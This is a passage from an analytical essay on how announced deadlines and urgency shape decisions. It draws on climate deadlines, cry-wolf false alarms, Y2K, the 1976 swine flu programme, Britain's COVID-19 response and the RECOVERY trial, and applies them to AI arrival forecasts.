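Evidence on officials is scarcer still. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff in which stories about AI's effects on society persuaded American state legislators just as well as expert information did. The experiment did not test how legislators respond to arrival dates, but if officials treat dates in the same way, a vivid account of one bad year might influence them more than a careful probability distribution.

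Nobody appears to have run the obvious next experiment, which is to give officials or AI researchers different forecasts and compare the plans they then draw up. Serious forecasters already disagree by a decade or more, so the experiment could use real forecasts and wouldn't need to invent experts. Each group could also read the reasoning behind its forecast, which would probably make it more believable than a date alone.

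## What happens when a deadline is announced and then passes?

Climate campaigners have years of experience attaching dates to warnings. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, released a special report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. Newspapers announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe, and 2030 became the deadline in speeches and on placards.

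The scientists had instead concluded that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years from 2018, if it continued at its current rate. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to the 12-year end of that range.

### From a temperature to a countdown

It took several steps to turn climate science into a date. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without saying what counted as dangerous. Over the next two decades they settled on 2°C of warming as the limit, and in 2015 they added 1.5°C as a harder goal. Scientists had meanwhile found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming exceeds the limit. Dividing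 the budget by a year's emissions gives the number of years until it runs out at that rate.

The IPCC put the remaining carbon budget at 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, and 580 billion for an even chance. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, so it had 10 or 14 years, depending on how much risk people would accept. Both figures assume that emissions stay constant. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero over 20 years, they would total 420 billion tonnes, and the world would never exceed the smaller budget.

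The climate also doesn't change abruptly at 1.5°C. Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, asked protesters in 2019 to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. He expected warming to reach 1.5°C around 2040, and pointed out that harm was already happening and would grow with each half-degree. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. A single year doesn't settle the long-term average, but no abrupt change was visible at that temperature.

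### The case against deadlines

Politicians who face a deadline can try to extend it instead of meeting it. Asayama and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. Governments could let the temperature pass 1.5°C and promise to bring it back down later by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Or they could reflect some sunlight away from the Earth, which would hold the temperature steady without cutting emissions. This would only borrow time, because the cooling would have to go on indefinitely unless somebody later removed the carbon. The argument draws on research into scarcity, in which people short of time or money concentrate on the immediate problem, neglect others and borrow too readily.

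They also fear for the credibility of climate science. If people expect disaster in 2030 and the year turns out much like 2029, some will decide that the scientists raised a false alarm. Deadlines may also appeal mostly to people who are already worried, and alienate those whose support a lasting policy would need.

Mike Hulme, a geographer and one of the five co-authors, argues in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (Issues in Science and Technology) that an emergency narrows policy to hitting a carbon target by a date. But carbon stands in for global temperature, global temperature for local weather, and local weather for human well-being, which also depends on much else. His example is the French carbon tax that Emmanuel Macron abandoned in 2018, which suited a climate emergency well but neglected the people who would have to pay it. Hulme also worries that governments in an emergency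 may suspend normal politics, and he can't see how anyone would declare a climate emergency over.

His remedy is to put the United Nations' 17 development goals, with their 169 targets, at the centre of any emergency. This would stop one number from crowding out everything else, but it would also make failure harder to spot. Voters can hold a government to a definite promise, such as net-zero emissions by 2030.

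Defenders of urgency reply that it moved people to act after decades of careful language had failed to. Rode (2019), in *Climate Emergency and Cities*, credits the emergency movement with giving voice to a new generation and changing the discussion among climate policymakers. Even Asayama and colleagues link the 12-year headlines to the school strikes, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the British parliament's emergency declaration.

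The deadline can't have started all of this, though. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC report came out, and Darebin, a suburban council in Melbourne, had declared the first climate emergency in December 2016. More plausibly, the deadline helped an existing movement grow. That could happen even if a nearer danger does little to motivate individuals, because a shared date helps people coordinate.

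### What councils did after declaring an emergency

In 2021, James Patterson and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies and expert writings on emergency framing. According to the University of Sussex's *Experts split over effectiveness of climate emergency declarations* (2021), they found that opinion was divided and that the framing could plausibly help or backfire. It can focus attention and give young activists a platform, but it can also exhaust people, polarise them or provoke them into doing the opposite of what campaigners want. By 2019 governments had made about 1,500 climate emergency declarations in 29 countries, and few had brought new plans, targets, administrative bodies or money. Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* adds that the danger of rushed decisions curtailing people's rights probably depends on how strong a country's democracy is.

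A deadline can spread quickly, as it did in London. Between January 2019 and January 2020, 28 of the 32 borough councils declared a climate emergency. Of these, 22 chose 2030 as their date for net-zero emissions. For *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021) asked 16 academics, policymakers and campaigners how this happened. Several described councils copying their neighbours, and one campaigner doubted that much thought had gone into the dates. Some councils' targets covered the whole borough's emissions, while others covered only the council's own. Merton said that it had no direct control over 97.5% of the emissions in its area.

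The declarations were narrow in the way Hulme feared. Only three of the 28 mentioned adapting to climate change, although councils have more control over flood defences than over emissions from residents' boilers and cars. One interviewee said councils had emergency funds but hadn't used them. Bromley refused to declare an emergency but set a net-zero target of 2029, a year earlier than the targets of most councils that declared one.

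Councils in Victoria, Australia, followed up more often. In *Climate emergency declarations by local governments – what comes next?* (npj Climate Action, 2025), Judy Bush and Andréanne Doyon examined the 39 that declared an emergency between 2016 and 2022. Of these, 34 went on to write a dedicated climate plan, according to *Beyond the words*, a summary of the results by the campaign site Climate Emergency Declaration. Of the 38 plans Bush and Doyon analysed, 30 mentioned all five of the things they looked for, including biodiversity, justice and Indigenous knowledge, though often only briefly. Plans take time to write, which may partly explain why these results look so much better than the worldwide picture in 2019.

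The declarations may not have produced the plans. The councils that declared were probably keener on climate policy to begin with, and 38 of the 39 belonged to regional climate alliances that help their members with planning. To separate the effect of declaring from the effects of prior interest and alliance membership, we need to look at councils that didn't declare.

Hicks (2025), in *Computational Analysis of Climate Policy*, compared councils in Victoria that had declared a climate emergency with those that hadn't. She built a tool on GPT-4 to read the councils' policies and checked its answers with policymakers from 11 councils. Councils that had declared were more likely to have a recent policy specifically about climate, and their policies paid more attention to urgency, priorities and fairness. *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy*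 (2025) applies the same tool to more than 90 documents from the same state, so it isn't independent support. It concludes that declaring influences policy, but such a comparison can't establish that. The tool also checks for signs of an "emergency mode", and a council that has just declared an emergency will tend to write that way whether or not it acts differently.

*Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?* (Maennig and Rohde, 2025) is the best-designed comparison. It uses data on German districts from 2015 to 2023 to test whether electric car registrations changed differently in districts that declared an emergency than in those that didn't. This difference-in-differences method allows for declaring districts having been greener from the start, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Maennig and Rohde found no significant effect.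 But a council resolution is a weak reason to buy a car, so a better test would look at something councils run themselves, such as their buildings and vehicles. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of that kind for emissions.

The councils' experience counts against Hulme's fear that officials would use emergencies to seize power. Hölscher, Smeds and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Crisis as catalyst?* and found little evidence of this. That is weak reassurance about national governments, because a council gains no special powers when it declares a climate emergency. The review also found that declarations had often raised the priority of climate policy and created new posts and teams to coordinate it, but had seldom led to new regulation.

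Urgency also seems to have faded well before the deadline. Of the 2,366 declarations that Hölscher and colleagues count, only 109 date from 2022 or later. Climate Emergency Declaration reports that some councils' declarations met a backlash in 2025 as right-wing populist parties gained influence. So most councils that chose 2030 will reach it with far less public attention than when they chose it, and perhaps under different leaders.

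### Do false alarms cost trust?

An earlier climate deadline expired in the middle of 2017. Prince Charles had warned in March 2009 that the world had less than 100 months to act. Sceptics still quote him, but the largest wave of climate protest came about two years after the deadline passed. Perhaps the protests would have been larger without such warnings. We can't know from a single case, so it helps to look at a field where people receive many warnings and researchers can count what happens next.

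LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had 354 volunteers decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting used part of their budget, but not salting brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer gave them advice, and for some volunteers it recommended salting on many nights when no ice formed. Those volunteers trusted and followed the advice less, a moderate cry-wolf effect. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no clear difference.

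People were more likely to trust and follow a weather warning that included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). That makes sense, because someone who hears "30% chance of ice" and sees no ice has no reason to feel deceived. In another experiment, forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation did nearly as well as probabilities alone at getting people to take precautions, and nearly as well as recommendations alone at stopping them from taking needless ones.

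In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. No tornado follows about three in four US tornado warnings, but this share varies from place to place. After controlling for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

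If false alarms caused those deaths, forecasters face a trade-off, because warning more readily catches more tornadoes but makes each warning less effective. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the two effects on casualties were about equal. However, they didn't observe whether people ignored sirens. Places with many false alarms might also have worse shelter or less visible tornadoes, in ways their data didn't capture.

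Surveys since then have disagreed about what residents do:

| | Do people notice how often local warnings are wrong? | Do they take less shelter where warnings are wrong more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Ripberger and colleagues (2015) | Partly | Probably, because people who think warnings are inaccurate trust forecasters less |
| Trainor and colleagues (2015) | No | Yes |
| Lim and colleagues (2019) | No | No |

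Joseph Ripberger's team asked people how they would respond to a hypothetical tornado warning, but saying you would take shelter is easier than doing it. Joseph Trainor's team found that false alarms changed people's behaviour even though people didn't know how common they were, which is hard to explain. JungKyu Rhys Lim's team surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern US states and found that they overestimated the accuracy of warnings. The team concluded that worries about complacency may be exaggerated.

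The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real but smaller and less reliable than the proverb suggests. False alarms may also do unusually little damage to trust in tornado warnings. A false alarm wastes half an hour, residents can see that the sky was threatening, and they get another warning within months. Someone who gives up a degree because they expect AI to arrive by 2028 loses far more if it doesn't. They have also heard only a handful of such forecasts, so one failure is a much larger share of the record they can judge by.

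### When a successful repair looks like a false alarm

A date can also pass without disaster because people acted on the warning. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read the year 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that computers in banks, power stations and hospitals would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and rewriting the faulty code. Almost nothing serious went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the "millennium bug" had been a hoax or a racket.

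The Y2K bug was real. Engineers could set a system's clock forward, watch it fail, repair it and test it again. Some faults still caused failures. A few days before the new year, thousands of British card machines stopped working because they checked dates several days ahead. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

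It is harder to say whether the Y2K repairs were worth their full price. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money was wasted, since countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. He attributed the waste to the incentives of officials, who would be blamed for any failure but not for spending too much to prevent one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because countries that started late relied less on computers and could install corrected software that American companies had already paid to develop. Still, it is the right kind of comparison, and it suggests that the most important repairs were valuable and the last ones probably weren't.

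Forecasts about AI could run into the same problem, with less evidence to settle the argument. Suppose that warnings persuade companies to slow down, and 2028 then passes without transformative AI. Sceptics will say that the danger was imaginary, and the people who gave the warnings will say that they prevented it. Nobody can rerun AI development without the slowdown to see what would have happened, and there is no repaired code to inspect. Safety campaigners could claim to have prevented a disaster in almost any quiet year, whereas the American officials who vaccinated the public in 1976 against a swine flu pandemic that never came couldn't claim that the vaccine had stopped it.

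Forecasters can protect themselves to some extent by stating their conditions in advance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues did so in November 2026 by making an exception for a deliberate slowdown, so their forecast won't have failed if companies do slow down. But this protects them only if someone can later establish whether a slowdown happened and how much difference it made, because otherwise forecasters could blame any missed date on a slowdown.

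### The year in the title

The scenario *AI 2027* shows both why people name a year and how doing so can affect their reputation. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues released it in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI automates AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everybody in 2030. The New York Times covered it on the day it appeared, and in May JD Vance, the American vice-president, mentioned in an interview that he had read it. A paper with a broad range of dates in its title, instead of a single year, would surely have had fewer readers in the White House.

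AI 2027's title also gave the scenario an unintended deadline. Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028 when it came out, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". To readers who knew only the title, a shift of about two years in a very wide distribution looked like a doomsday prediction being postponed.

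By November 2026, the team's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had returned to 2027, so anyone who had dismissed the scenario in January as a false alarm had decided too early. Sceptics can still fairly complain that a forecast can look impossible to refute if it keeps moving in both directions. The team's best answer is that it also makes predictions that can be checked sooner. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 and reported that progress had been slower than in their scenario, which suggests they weren't just defending it.

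Ord's warning about single years applies here, because listeners supply a narrow range that the forecaster never had in mind. A little arithmetic shows how much trust this can destroy. Suppose a listener gives probability r to a forecaster being reliable. The forecaster puts the chance of AI arriving by a certain date at p. If the forecaster is unreliable, the true chance is a lower number, q. When the date passes without AI, the listener's trust should become

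r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + (1 − r)(1 − q)]

Suppose a listener starts with 50% trust in a forecaster (r) and thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening by the deadline if the forecaster is wrong (q). When the deadline passes without the event, the listener's trust should fall only to 42% after a 30% forecast, but below 10% after a 90% forecast. A listener who heard the 30% forecast as a flat prediction will lower their trust roughly as far as if it had been 90%, when only the drop to 42% is justified.

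If AI arrives by the announced date, a cautious forecaster gains less trust than a bold one. People who want attention in the short run therefore have a reason to sound surer than they are, and if they turn out to be wrong, their colleagues also lose credibility.

### Why an honest date can keep receding

The forecast date for transformative AI can recede even when the forecaster is honest, though a receding date can also be a sign of bad faith. Critics sometimes say that such AI is always a few years away, like the end of the world in a sect that keeps recalculating. Ord quotes a distribution from Kokotajlo that puts 28% in the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 35% in the next. Kokotajlo's median was then 2030, about four years away. If the current term ends without transformative AI and nothing else changes his mind, only the other 72% of the distribution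 remains. Half of that is 36%, just over the amount in the next term, so the new median falls in early 2033, which would still be four years away after three years had passed.

When a forecast has a long tail, each year that passes without the predicted event removes some of the early probability and makes the distant dates relatively more likely. This moves the median later, so a listener can't tell an honest forecaster from an alarmist just from seeing it move. They also need to know whether it moved about as much as the original distribution implied, and how the forecaster's shorter-range predictions turned out.

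### A date for thinking again

In 2025, a writer using the name Valentine published *Consider Chilling Out in 2028* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Valentine proposed that people agree in advance to pause and seriously question their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in 2025. Valentine suspected that some of the fear comes from personal distress that has become attached to AI. Someone frightened in that way would replace a missed date with a new one and never feel safe enough to stop.

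Commenters disputed both the diagnosis and the date. It is unfair to dismiss an argument because of the mood of the person making it, since a frightened person can still be right. Some of those who worry most never expected AI by 2028. Kokotajlo's distribution always made it more likely that 2028 would pass without AI, so that outcome could justify only a small change in beliefs about timing, and it would be even weaker evidence about danger. If AI arrives in 2040 instead of 2028, researchers have 12 more years to make it safe, but the delay itself doesn't make the AI any safer.

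The test is also vague. Given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, 2028 will probably not feel like 2025 to anyone who follows the field closely, but it might to a nurse or a builder. One person could see the start of an intelligence explosion in the same year that another saw better software, and each could think the test supported their view.

Valentine's suggestion is more useful for deciding when to review plans than for judging whether AI is dangerous. A person who has skipped a degree, run down their savings or worked every weekend because time was short has made choices that depend heavily on the date, even if their view of the danger doesn't. An uneventful 2028 would be a good reason to reconsider those choices. The review would be harder to avoid if they had already written down what they expected AI to be doing by then, in terms that someone who disagrees could check.

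## Did urgency help or harm decisions in pandemics?

Governments have responded to pandemic threats both too hastily and too slowly. In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against an epidemic that never came. In early 2020 Britain waited for weeks while infections doubled every few days. Investigators later reconstructed both decisions in detail, so we can judge them by what people knew at the time as well as by their outcomes.

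### A new flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976, many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, came down with respiratory illnesses. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that he and three others had caught swine flu. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and that few people under 50 would have any protection against the new virus.

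Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote *The Swine Flu Affair* at the request of the next administration's health secretary, using files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. By early March, investigators had found 13 sick men and signs of up to 500 infections, all at Fort Dix. When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they never compared their numbers. They agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

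David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a nine-page memo addressed to the health secretary but meant for President Gerald Ford. He described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and cited the deaths from the 1918 flu. He presented four options, framing three so that the reader would reject them. The fourth was to vaccinate 213 million people in three months for about $134 million. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in eggs, which they had to buy within about two weeks, so Sencer called the choice "go or no go".

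Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the warning moved up the government. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how probable a pandemic was, an official told him "unknown". That same day Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". His claim assumed that the virus would spread and that it would be as deadly as in 1918, both of which were uncertain. If each had a 2% chance and they were independent, the chance of both was one in 2,500. Even at 20% each, it was one in 25.

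On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, then offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody came. Alexander hadn't been invited to the meeting. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, standing between Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. He later explained that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

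Problems with children's doses and legal liability delayed the first injections until 1 October. More than 40 million people were vaccinated over the next ten weeks. In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. The CDC showed no interest in the first case, but others soon followed, and a survey of neurologists in eleven states suggested that vaccination raised the risk. Ford suspended the campaign on 16 December, when there was still no swine flu. Later figures put the risk of the syndrome at about one in 105,000 and the risk of death at one in two million, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people.

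### Two decisions with one deadline

Neustadt and Fineberg list seven faults in the decision-making, including overconfidence in theories built on thin evidence and a failure to prepare to reconsider. The most relevant here is "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". Their closing chapter, *Reflections*, explains that the two-week deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Officials could have ordered it in March and decided later whether to inject people, perhaps after a second outbreak of a stated size. But White House officials seemed to see no reason to separate the two decisions. "So why decide twice?" recalled Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director.

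Sencer's staff had an argument for deciding only once. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and in that time flu could spread through a city and be carried by aeroplane to others. A colleague also imagined the scandal if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that sceptical state officials claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of another outbreak. But the officials said this after the danger had passed, and nobody tested it.

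Rough arithmetic suggests that the CDC's case was stronger in March than it looks today. Vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100 of them at the rate observed later. Suppose that, if a pandemic came, waiting for a second outbreak would have meant 8,500 extra deaths, about a quarter of an older estimate of American deaths in the 1968 pandemic. Vaccinating everyone in advance would then save lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above 1.2%. The advisers' private estimates in March were all higher than that, but by October, after eight months without another outbreak, a fair estimate could easily have been below that. Separating the decisions would have let officials use those eight months of evidence in the second one.

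Nobody did a calculation of this kind in 1976. Reuel Stallones, one of the CDC's advisers, described the committee's reasoning as a table of four outcomes, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as a failure. This is the expected-value rule with the harm from a false alarm set to zero, so any probability of a pandemic above zero is enough to justify acting. Mathews reasoned similarly, partly because he thought voters would never forgive a government that had decided a 2% risk wasn't worth the money.

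Urgency was only one cause. Several people involved saw the campaign as a chance to show the public what preventive medicine could do, and some had grown up on family stories of 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg put more blame on the way these personal agendas came together than on haste. But the deadline left people outside the CDC almost no time to scrutinize the proposal, and some aides who disliked it felt unable to object. One of them called the memo "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford turned it down.

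### Britain's lost month

Delay does more harm in an epidemic than in most crises because infections multiply. If the number of cases doubles every d days, then

cases after t days = cases now × 2^(t/d)

If cases double every three days, 1,000 cases become about 5,000 in a week. Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling group at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the British epidemic had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020. At that rate, it grew by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7 each week.

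Waiting for proof is especially harmful because the proof arrives late. People who died of COVID-19 had typically caught it around three weeks earlier, and an epidemic that doubles every four days grows 38-fold in that time. A minister who relied on the death count was therefore responding to the epidemic as it had been weeks earlier, when it was much smaller.

Careful procedure sometimes made this worse. Ferguson's group published its first estimate of how many infected people would die on 11 February. The government's modelling committee wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups, and didn't include one in its consensus statement until March. Ferguson has a stake in arguing that people should have listened to him sooner, but the dates support him. Waiting for a second opinion is usually sensible, but it is riskier when the situation could change a lot within a month.

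In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the response of Britain's four governments was "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Its chair, Hallett, calls February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*. Ministers knew that up to 80% of the population might catch the virus in a reasonable worst case, and it had become clear that the test and trace system could not cope. But the health department had assured them that the country was well prepared, and too few people were being tested to show how far the virus had already spread.

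Ministers then had to hurry. They advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. Hallett accepts that by then they had no choice, but blames them for getting into that position. None of the four governments had a plan for imposing or ending a lockdown, and they hadn't properly examined how closing schools would affect children. They could have done that work in February without committing themselves to anything, so their lack of urgency then caused much of the haste in March.

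By the autumn of 2020, ministers had far better data and clear warnings of a second wave. Even so, the British, Welsh and Northern Irish governments again acted late or too weakly, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

### How much was one week worth?

The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. The number comes from a model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021).

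| First lockdown in England | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| On the actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

Another week of delay would have added about 84,000 deaths, more than three times the number that acting a week earlier would have prevented. We would expect this asymmetry from exponential growth.

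The figure of 23,000 is much less certain than the inquiry first made it sound. The inquiry's executive summary said modelling had "established" the reduction. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording could mislead the public. The regulator had also asked Ferguson what the model assumed, and learned that it moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

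Wood and Wit (2021) make a more fundamental criticism in *Was R &lt; 1 before the English lockdowns?* Knock and colleagues had allowed the trend in transmission to change only on 12 chosen dates, when the government made announcements or introduced measures. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model to infer the timing of changes from the data. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown began. They conclude that there is "no sound basis" for using the original model to estimate how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved. A separate reconstruction from death records, *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021), also suggests an early decline, though it shares an author with the critique.

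If Wood and Wit are right, the inquiry overestimates the effect of the compulsory lockdown and underestimates that of the milder measures before it. That would weaken the case for ordering people to stay at home on 16 March but strengthen the case for giving the milder advice a week earlier. Hallett also favours giving that advice earlier, since she thinks it might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary. In another simulation, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, bringing all the measures forward by a week led to 34,000 fewer deaths by June and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. These models share the assumption that people would have complied just as well when fewer of their neighbours were ill, which nobody can check. The critics and the inquiry disagree mainly about which measures worked, and much less about whether it was wise to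 wait a week.

When officials did hurry, the haste also caused harm. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that officials exaggerated some risks of the virus and played down the risks of the restrictions. On 22 March 2020, the government's behavioural advisers recommended that "the perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among people who felt safe, including some who did so because their age group had a low death rate. Wood and colleagues also estimate that the response cost over £300,000 for each year of life saved, more than ten times what the health service usually pays for the same benefit from a drug. They attribute a trillion pounds of borrowing and lost business to the restrictions, although an uncontrolled epidemic would also have kept customers away. Even so, ministers should at least have tried to make such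 an estimate before they acted.

### Quick research, mostly poor

Researchers also had to choose between speed and care. In March 2020, a French team reported that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine cleared the coronavirus from patients. The team had compared 20 treated patients with 16 others, without assigning them at random. Within about a week, the American drug regulator authorised emergency use of the drug in hospitals, then withdrew the authorisation in June.

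Most early trials of COVID-19 treatments were too small to show whether the treatments worked. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration counted nearly 2,900 trial arms (groups of patients on one treatment) and judged that only about 5% were both randomised and large enough to give a usable answer.

A useful drug might lower the death rate from 25.7% to 22.9%. In a trial with 50 patients on the drug and 50 without it, chance can easily shift the difference by 17 percentage points either way, so the trial will almost certainly miss a benefit of 2.8 points. An 80% chance of detecting that benefit requires about 3,700 patients in each group. A hundred small trials of a hundred different drugs can therefore enroll more patients than one large trial without showing whether any of the drugs works.

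Published papers were worse than usual too. In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Richard Jung and colleagues (2021) compared 686 COVID-19 papers with earlier papers from the same journals. The journals accepted the COVID-19 papers after a median of 13 days, compared with 110 for the earlier ones, and the COVID-19 papers scored lower for every type of study. Terence Quinn and colleagues (2021) assessed papers that four leading medical journals published during the first wave, and rated a third of the COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, compared with about three-quarters of the papers on other subjects.

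Speed may not explain the whole difference. Because the disease was new, the first papers were bound to include rough observations that editors would have rejected for a familiar illness, and some were useful. But the comparison by Jung and colleagues shows that the difference was not due only to the literature containing more of the weaker types of study.

### How one trial was both fast and sound

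The RECOVERY trial (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy) began in Britain in the same weeks. Its organisers planned it in two days, according to *Benefit assessment of digital health applications*, and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, nine days after submitting the protocol. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that they had randomised 11,303 people by 8 June. Eight days later, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The dexamethasone comparison involved 6,425 patients, of whom 2,104 received the drug.

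| Patients' condition when they joined | Died within 28 days, with dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The steroid prevented about one death for every eight ventilated patients who received it. It didn't help patients who needed no support with breathing, and may have harmed them. Until these results, the World Health Organization (WHO) had advised doctors not to give steroids routinely. Doctors who followed that advice would have lost some ventilated patients the drug could have saved, but giving steroids to everybody might have harmed patients with milder cases.

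RECOVERY also showed that hydroxychloroquine didn't work. Among patients given the drug, 27.0% died, compared with 25.0% of those who had usual care. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* calls this finding "somewhat overlooked", even though it could save many lives by stopping doctors from using the drug.

In the drift-diffusion model, a person can decide sooner by settling for less evidence or by gathering it faster. The small trials mostly settled for less evidence, while RECOVERY gathered it faster. Its organisers kept random assignment and a large number of patients, which made the answer reliable, and gave up things that mattered less. For example, doctors knew which drug a patient was getting, which would be a serious flaw in a trial that asked patients how they felt but has little effect on a count of deaths. Forms were short, and only a few simple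 criteria decided who could join.

Much of what made this possible existed before the pandemic. The National Institute for Health Research already had a network that supported trials in hospitals across the country, and RECOVERY eventually ran in 177 hospital organisations, according to *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*. The design came largely from ISIS-2, a 1980s heart-attack trial. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that ISIS-2 succeeded by adding almost no work for busy hospital staff. The health service also held patient records in a form researchers could use, which, according to *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials*, made it faster to recruit patients and analyse results.

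RECOVERY also had some unplanned advantages. *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents* points out that very large numbers of patients arrived at once with a disease that had no proven treatment. Hospitals moved their research staff onto COVID-19 studies. Most of the drugs were old ones with known side effects, and researchers needed only 28 days to see who had survived. A cancer trial has few of these advantages, and a study of whether an AI system will behave safely after release may have none, but others can still copy RECOVERY's preparation.

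### Panic, then neglect

Preparation has to happen when people feel no urgency and money for it is hard to find. REMAP-CAP, another large COVID-19 trial, had started before the pandemic. The review *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* quotes researchers who recalled "a low sense of urgency for pandemic preparedness" in those years, and payments too small to compete with other studies for intensive care units' attention.

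In 2017 a working group convened by the World Bank named this pattern "panic and neglect". American spending illustrates it. The CDC's main grant for state and local emergency preparedness grew rapidly after the 2001 attacks, to about $940 million a year, then shrank to $675 million by 2020, before adjusting for inflation. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola in December 2014. As Zika spread in February 2016, the White House asked for $1.9 billion. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, after the summer mosquito season. In the meantime, officials paid for much of the Zika response with money left over from Ebola.

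COVID-19 hasn't broken the cycle. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, set up that year to help fill the gap, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. It asked for at least $2 billion more in 2024, and by that autumn donors had promised about half. In August 2025 the American health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, saying it would favour other types of vaccine. The WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than its staff first proposed. The United States, historically the WHO's largest donor, left the organisation in January 2026.

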